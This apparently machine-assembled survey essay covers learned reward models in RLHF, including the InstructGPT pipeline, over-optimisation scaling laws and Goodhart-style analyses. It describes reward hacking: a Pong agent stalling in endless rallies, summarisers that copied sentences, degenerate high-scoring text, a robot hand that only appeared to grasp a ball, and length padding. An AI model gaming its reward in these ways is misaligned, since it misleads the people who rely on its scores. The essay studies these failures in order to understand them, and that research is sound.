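# Is a learned reward model a sound default for alignment? Over-optimisation, direct preference optimisation and verifiable rewards

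## A reward learned from human comparisons becomes standard (2017–2022)

A reward model is a neural network that gives an answer a single score, which is higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers train it on human comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The network learns to score the chosen answer above the other. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it is one of the main techniques of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems developed with RLHF.

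A language model is first trained to predict text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it produces an answer by drawing tokens one after another. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earned higher rewards. Researchers call this system a policy. Here the policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

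### Goals that are easy to judge and hard to write down

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and outside games one is seldom available. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often leads to behaviour that satisfies it without being what the designer wanted. Demonstrating the task may not work either, if the robot's body is very unlike a human one. But a person who watches the robot can usually tell a good attempt from a bad one. Lambert (2026) observes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that the same holds for text, since people want a model to follow their intent and be helpful, but nobody has an exact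 formula for either.

Having a person score every attempt was impractical because these systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people about a small sample and trained a network to predict their judgements on the rest. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained with 700 of these comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, the researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward formula.

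Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It worked with little data for simple matters of style. After 5,000 judgements, raters preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 judgements, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Because copying is quick to check for and copied sentences are usually true, the researchers suspected that hurried raters had rewarded copying rather than the quality they wanted.

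A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and much closer supervision of the raters, who now agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the references. The models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion parameters length accounted for about a third of the gap between them and the imitation models. ROUGE, a standard hand-written metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary, was a poor alternative to the learned reward. It agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models, and about 50%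 of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the models trained with feedback.

### The pipeline, step by step

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to open-ended requests like those customers sent to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. They called the resulting models InstructGPT, and the sequence of steps they used became standard.

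The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by next-token prediction on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already attempts the task, and it also serves as the reference policy, a fixed model that later training should stay close to. Developers could in principle stop here and collect more demonstrations, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. For qualities such as tone or politeness, there is also no single correct answer to imitate.

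The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Usually only one contractor judged each prompt. When more than one did, they agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

The third step fits the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer that produces next-token probabilities, and had the network output one number instead. To turn that number into a prediction about people, they used a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model, after a paper of 1952 on ranking by paired comparison:

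P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average, over all compared pairs, of

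loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the network scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction is stronger.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. A score of 3 means that an answer is likely to beat one that scores 1 on the same prompt, not that it is good. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. A single score per answer also can't show why raters disagree. If 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the model assigns a gap of 1 whether everyone finds the two nearly equal or the raters split into two camps with strong, opposite preferences.

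Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human choices by splitting their contractors into five groups and training on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, which suggests that the models learned something more general than the habits of particular raters. It also means that the score used in the next step doesn't match a human judge's choice in more than a quarter of cases.

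Reinforcement learning is the last step, and it needs no further human labels. The policy receives a prompt, writes an answer, and gets the reward model's score for it. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score over prompts x and the policy's answers y. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the reference's, in units called nats. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat.

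One can write down the policy that solves this problem exactly. Ziegler and colleagues give it in the form

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The best policy weights the reference policy's probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write two answers whose scores differ by 1. With β = 1, the best policy writes the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so choosing a small β means placing great confidence in the reward model.

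Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model learned from, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test that rewarded cheerful text, the model produced high-scoring but meaningless strings of words such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

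In practice, developers approach the optimum in small steps, and InstructGPT did so using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples answers from the current policy and compares their rewards with those that a second network, the value model, predicted. It then makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable and those of worse-than-expected answers less probable, limiting the size of each change so that one batch of scores cannot shift the policy too far. Wang and colleagues note that a developer has to hold four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model. This memory requirement was one reason for the later interest in direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparison pairs without a separate reward model.

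### What InstructGPT showed

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare answers to prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. The contractors preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

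Those comparisons measure the combined effect of all the human data, including demonstrations. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against a 175-billion-parameter model given only supervised fine-tuning is a closer estimate of what the reward model added. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the models had not simply learned their trainers' preferences.

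InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when a prompt told it to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. Training also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, though Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of that loss by mixing ordinary next-token prediction back in during reinforcement learning. The full training run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3.

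A developer reading these results in 2022 could conclude that users would see more improvement from a modest amount of human labelling than from a hundredfold increase in model size. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's three-step recipe (he counts the comparisons and the reward model as one step) was "the standard" for a few years. Recipes have since grown more complicated. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that by 2026 several developers trained separate specialist models for mathematics, code and other fields and merged them into one. But Liu and colleagues still present training a reward model and then optimising the policy as the standard framework for aligning language models with human values.

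Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of a particular group, some 40 contractors who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts sent by OpenAI's customers. The models tended to hedge even when a simple question had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was because they had asked contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had learned that preference. Contractors also put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

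### Proxy, gold and the question of a sound default

In all of this work, training optimised a score that stood in for the quality of the answers. Researchers call this score the proxy reward. To check whether answers improve as the proxy rises, they need a stronger measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements, which they call the gold reward. The gold reward is also imperfect, because human judges make mistakes, as the copied summaries showed.

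A developer can optimise against the proxy by using reinforcement learning to change the policy, or by using best-of-n, which samples n answers to a prompt from the existing policy and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. With n = 1 the reward model has no influence. As n grows, the result depends more on the reward model's scores, including their errors. Because best-of-n doesn't change the policy, it is an easy way to study the effects of selecting by a proxy.

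Goodhart's law, an old warning from economics, applies to such selection: a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. A proxy and its gold reward may give similar scores to ordinary answers but different scores to the unusual ones that a search for high scores finds. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while real quality falls, and Stiennon and colleagues had already observed it with their summaries. Reward hacking is a narrower term for gaining reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward, without doing the task as intended. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the game's true reward, and the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which produced endless rallies.

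Anyone watching such a rally sees at once that something is wrong, but other failures are harder to spot. Ziegler and colleagues admitted that they had failed to detect and penalise the copying while their summarisation models were training. In another of their runs, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote fluent text, but it was now optimising for the lowest human ratings, and it produced sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

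A default is what a developer uses unless there is a reason not to. InstructGPT gave developers good reason to make a learned reward model their default, but its evidence came from a particular strength of optimisation, with a penalty that kept the policy near its starting point and with people checking the results. A learned reward is a sound default only if optimising it produces more of what people actually want across the whole range in which developers use it, and if developers can notice when it stops doing so. Any method that replaces the reward model has to meet the same two conditions.

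## Over-optimisation against reward models is measured (2020–2022)

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against their reward model before its scores became useless. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the model, with 1.3 billion parameters, using weaker and weaker KL penalties. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references.

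Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preference fell as the model's score rose. One heavily optimised policy had moved about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the policies in the main results. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of quite different posts had the same row of question marks in the middle and nearly the same plea for help at the end.

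The pleas may come from a flaw that Stiennon and colleagues found in a separate test. They added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the writers aren't asking for advice. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary above the original about two times in three. A 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about one time in four.

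The researchers also used best-of-n to select summaries by ROUGE, the word-overlap metric. Human preference peaked after less optimisation, and at a much lower level, than with any of the learned reward models. Over-optimisation therefore also occurs with hand-written rewards.

### A reward model stands in for the raters

Each point on such a curve requires new human judgements, and a precise curve requires a great many because the differences between points are small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they defined as the gold reward.

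Gao and colleagues first used the policy to generate pairs of answers to InstructGPT's prompts, scored both answers with the gold model, and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the gold model. The researchers then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy by PPO or best-of-n, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

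One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 samples was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a higher proxy score, 0.90, but a gold score of −0.34. Results on a single prompt are erratic like this, but the gold score averaged over many prompts rises smoothly, levels off and then falls.

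### A scale for the amount of optimisation

To plot that curve, the researchers needed to measure how much they had optimised. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post by two of the three, uses the KL divergence from the starting policy. If a developer keeps sampling until an answer falls in the top 1% by proxy score, the divergence is −log 0.01, or about 4.6 nats. Restricting the choice to the top 0.01% doubles the divergence to about 9.2 nats.

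For best-of-n there is a standard formula, which Stiennon and colleagues had already used:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula for the divergence between best-of-n sampling and the starting policy follows from treating each answer's proxy score as a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single sample is equally likely to have any percentile. The best of n samples has a percentile with density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/n, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.6 nats for the best of 4 samples, 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 and 10 nats for the best of 60,000. Because the divergence grows roughly with log n, each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

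Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, not always its exact value. If a model has only two possible answers and gives them equal probability, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include repeats, which is usually true of paragraph-length answers but not of yes-or-no answers.

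### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues wrote their laws in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward R, measured from the starting policy, followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The researchers fitted α and β to each setup. In the best-of-n law, α is the initial slope, the gain per unit of distance before the proxy's errors matter much, and β determines how quickly those errors overtake the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

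The table below shows the best-of-n law with α = 1 and β = 0.2. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not values from the experiments.

| d | KL (nats) | Samples n | Gold gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

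The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who takes 150 or 22,000 samples does nearly as well as one who takes the optimal number. In practice, the compute needed for sampling limits over-optimisation by best-of-n, since nobody is likely to take the 200 billion samples that would cancel the whole gain.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Under their law for reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The law can't hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep slope, but the other forms the researchers tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

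A curve with two adjustable coefficients can fit many sets of points after the fact, so a prediction made in advance is better evidence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), the form predicted the new gold scores well. The proxy score rose roughly in line with d, but they found no simple formula for it that extrapolated well.

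Reinforcement learning also had to move the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, and it moved further before quality fell. Stiennon and colleagues had noticed something similar with summaries: at equal reward, raters judged the two methods about equally good, but the PPO policy was further from its starting point. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore no guide to a safe limit for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

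### What shifts the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. With the policy and data held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for all sizes and let only β fall as the proxy grew. They attributed the downturn in quality mainly to optimisation leading to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. This is extremal Goodhart, one of four types in an existing classification. If so, a smaller β means that a larger proxy scores unfamiliar answers more reliably.

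More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times left it unchanged. The researchers had expected larger proxies to need fewer comparisons to cross the threshold, and other experiments inside OpenAI suggested that they do, so the shared threshold may be specific to this setup. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data.

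Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation when Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although a stronger policy could in principle find the proxy's flaws faster. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. They cautioned that two sizes are too few to rule out a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) repeats the caution and compares the result with other experiments in which more capable systems often exploited a misspecified reward more, with a higher proxy reward and a lower true one.

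Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty used in the standard recipe. They set it to zero in most runs and varied it in one experiment, where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. At any given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between the two. It affected quality only by making the policy settle closer to where it started, much as stopping training early would.

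If that holds generally, the penalty only keeps a developer from optimising too far, and the developer still has to find out where that point is. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, and they had mostly used the defaults for PPO. PPO's limit on the size of each update also indirectly slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and the researchers didn't know why.

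Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own law, without running the experiment. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in every round, the final gold reward is

R = d(α − β·log d + β·log k)

Splitting the training into two rounds adds 0.69·β·d, and going from two rounds to four adds the same amount again. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in later work by Wolf and colleagues, in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but each round helped less than the one before.

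### How much a set of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean scaling law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They argue that if a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move at most K nats from its starting point, the attainable gain in gold reward scales as √min(log M, K). The smaller of log M and K would then limit the gain, and increasing only the other would not raise it.

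They derive this from a simplified model. It has a large pool of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer in the pool relevant with probability p, which represents how far comparisons collected on some prompts carry over to others. The developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. Under these assumptions no policy can gain more than

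σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so it gains nothing on average. The part of the limit that depends on K comes from how far a policy moves from that starting point. By an inequality from information theory, a policy within K nats of the starting policy gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 on average, for any positive t. This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K).

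The part that depends on M follows from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about other answers. Even a developer who knew the exact reward of every compared answer could do no better than pick the best relevant one. The highest of N draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2·log N) above the average.

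Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. The developer compares every pair among √(2M) answers, which takes no more than M comparisons and reveals their full ranking, and then chooses the top-ranked relevant answer. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow roughly as log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

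The data limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. With p = 1, the limit is 4.45σ for 10,000 comparisons and 5.39σ for 1,000,000, so a hundred times as much labelling raises it by only about a fifth. Raising it by another fifth would take about 850 million comparisons. If each answer is relevant to only one prompt in a thousand, the same hundredfold increase raises the limit by 58%, though from a lower base.

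To test the law, the researchers used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them to make 300,000 comparisons, and trained the proxies on varying numbers of these, from 600 upwards. They then used each proxy to select answers to 128 new prompts by best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached.

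For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns. The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because a curve in log M explained 99.0%. For the two larger proxies, the difference between the √(log M) and log M fits was statistically significant but small. The good fit down to 600 comparisons also makes a sharp threshold near 2,000, like the one Gao and colleagues saw, unlikely.

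The law still fit well under two changes to the experiment. Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that approximates the best policy under a KL penalty, and the fit hardly changed. They also made the labels noisy, so that about a third of them disagreed with the gold model's ranking. This made the fits somewhat looser, at 95% to 96%, and log M fit marginally better for the smallest proxy. The gold scores did not follow a bell curve exactly, so the law doesn't seem to need that assumption in practice. But the researchers haven't yet tested it with human preferences or by training a policy. The theorem also limits only what is attainable, and doesn't predict how fast quality falls when a developer over-optimises against an actual reward model.

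### The limits of gold-model experiments

All these experiments with synthetic labels use a gold model to define quality, and that model also learned from data. The riddle about the sponge is a small example of the problem. When Gao and colleagues took the best of 30,000 samples, they got a sentence describing a pothole as "a structural vulnerability". The gold model scored it at 0.55, above the 0.48 it had given the correct answer, so it counted as an improvement in the experiment.

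The most serious errors are those the gold model shares with the proxy, because the results don't reveal them. If both models overrate long answers, optimisation makes the answers longer and both scores rise, so the experiment records a gain that readers wouldn't notice or would dislike. In other InstructGPT experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They acknowledged that reward models may be substantially correlated, and theirs all came from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues took the gold model and the proxies from different families, which probably reduces the overlap but can't remove errors that both families learned from similar human data. Where the models share errors, quality as judged by people may peak earlier than the gold score.

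Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human raters, so the shape of the curve is not an artefact of the synthetic setup. Their evidence covers a single task and only a few levels of optimisation, so it can't confirm the formulas or coefficients. Gao and colleagues also advised against extrapolating their laws far. Their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the laws might not hold for models that are.

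Gao and colleagues' experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. They said their main limitation was that real training has a further gap, between the labels and what people actually want. They give the example of a robot hand trained on human feedback, which learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The raters had approved of this, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded it too. Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels, but the noise was random, so it doesn't represent this kind of error. More comparisons average out random mistakes but don't correct a mistake that most raters make in the same direction.

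## Theory explains why a learned score can be exploited (2022–2024)

Critics of RLHF often call scalar (single-number) reward models hackable, which tends to conflate three separate problems. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it estimates some scores wrongly. It also combines many values and many people's preferences into one number, which loses information. Finally, it learns what raters approve of, which can differ from the goal they are supposed to be judging.

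More data helps with only one of these problems. Unlimited comparisons, fitted perfectly, would eliminate the estimation error, but the score would still merge the views of raters who disagree. If all the comparisons came from one perfectly consistent person, the disagreement would disappear too, though that person might still approve of a wrong answer because it looked right.

### Errors in the estimated score

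Gao and colleagues took their classification of Goodhart effects from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises its four types. Regressional Goodhart comes from the ordinary difference between a proxy and a goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search for high scores reaches cases where the proxy relates to the goal differently than it ordinarily does. In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy may leave the goal unchanged. In adversarial Goodhart, an adversary games the proxy.

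The regressional effect has a simple formula. Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true quality plus noise. Quality and noise are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score x, the probability of true quality v is proportional to

e^(−v² / 2Var(true)) · e^(−(x − v)² / 2Var(noise))

The first factor reflects how common quality v is, and the second how common the noise is that would make up the rest of the score. As a function of v, the product is another bell curve, whose centre is where v/Var(true) = (x − v)/Var(noise). Solving for v gives the expected quality:

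E[true | proxy = x] = x · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise have equal variances, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the expected quality is only 1. The proxy score overstates quality in both cases, but the fraction in the formula is always positive, so a higher score still means higher expected quality. With equal variances, raising the proxy score from 4 to 8 raises expected quality from 2 to 4. Regressional Goodhart alone makes gains smaller than they appear but does not lower expected quality, so it cannot explain the decline that Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues measured.

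*Embedded Agency* suggests that the regressional effect is the easiest to correct, because a developer can use Bayes' rule to shrink each score towards the average. This can change which answer ranks first only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An answer that scores 4 with a noise variance of 3 has an expected quality of 1, while one that scores 3 with a noise variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5, so the lower-scoring answer is the better choice.

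### Length as a misleading feature

Answer length is a common example of causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues describe a case in which informative answers are better and longer, so a reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality. Optimising against that model produces longer answers that are no better. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) studies correlations with length in RLHF, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists wordiness among the surface features that remain when developers reduce complex preferences to one number.

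Training a model to increase a feature that predicts quality can lower quality. Suppose an answer's length is the sum of its information and its padding, which are independent, have the same variance and are measured from their averages. Suppose also that each unit of information adds 1 to quality and each unit of padding subtracts 0.25. Longer answers are then better on average. Among existing answers that are 4 units longer than average, the typical one has 2 extra units of information and 2 of padding, so its quality is 1.5 above average. But if padding is easier to produce than information, training for length may add 4 units of padding alone to an average answer, making it just as long but with quality 1 below average.

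Length did predict quality in the original answers, but the prediction fails after training because training has changed how the answers become long. Testing on held-out comparisons would not reveal this failure in advance if the held-out answers came from the original policy.

### When rare errors are very large

The regressional formula assumes that noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), which makes extreme errors very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also analyses other distributions, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the noise is normal. If the noise instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. A very high score then most likely comes from a single enormous error, with quality contributing almost nothing, whereas with bell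 curves it most likely comes from high quality combined with a large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether RLHF's KL penalty protects against such errors. They modelled the proxy reward as true utility plus error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as the value rises. They proved that if the proxy reward has a finite mean and is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true utility is light-tailed, any gain in average true utility over the reference policy vanishes as the divergence approaches zero.

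For example, suppose an answer's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The reference policy then writes an answer with a reward above 1,000,000 about once in 10¹⁸ samples. Now suppose a new policy writes one of these answers every 100,000 samples and otherwise behaves as before. The average reward rises by at least 10, although 99,999 answers in 100,000 are as good or bad as before. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, because it weights each answer's change in log probability by how often the new policy writes that answer, and the extreme answers are still rare. If rewards exceeded t with probability e^(−t) instead, gaining 10 points in this way would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

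The proof allows the error to depend on quality, but it assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as in a standard reward model. More importantly, it shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that when a developer subtracts an ordinary KL penalty from the reward, reward and divergence are more likely to both grow, which could still allow quality to improve. They are more worried about training that aims for a fixed KL divergence. They argue informally that a policy can then raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay within the limit by letting the quality of its other answers fall.

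Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed errors is much more favourable. If utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises utility without bound. Under these conditions, a reward model can make errors everywhere and still be safe to optimise. They also proved, under slightly stronger conditions, a result for optimisation without a KL penalty, where one keeps only answers above a reward threshold. If error is heavy-tailed, average utility returns to its starting level as the threshold rises.

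The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 strings written by a Llama chat model with Starling alone. The rewards looked approximately normal, except for Starling's on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed for attacking language models. A policy that wrote the best string from this search 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model but gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

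This is decent evidence that these two models don't have the kind of error that defeats a KL penalty. But the tests measured the distribution of rewards, not of errors, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed error without proving it. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

These results imply that light-tailed error that is independent of quality shouldn't cause the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error isn't independent, because the features that a reward model overrates may also make answers worse. They allow for other explanations, including heavy-tailed error in OpenAI's reward models.

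Dependence changes the regressional formula by adding a covariance:

E[true | proxy = x] = x · (Var(true) + Cov(true, noise)) / Var(proxy)

For normal distributions, the relation between the proxy and quality is still a straight line, so quality either always rises with the proxy or always falls. Quality can rise and then fall only if error relates to quality differently in extreme answers than in ordinary ones. This is extremal Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues had proposed as the main cause. It fits their data, but none of these calculations explains why a particular reward model's extreme answers should be bad.

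### No imperfect proxy is safe for every policy

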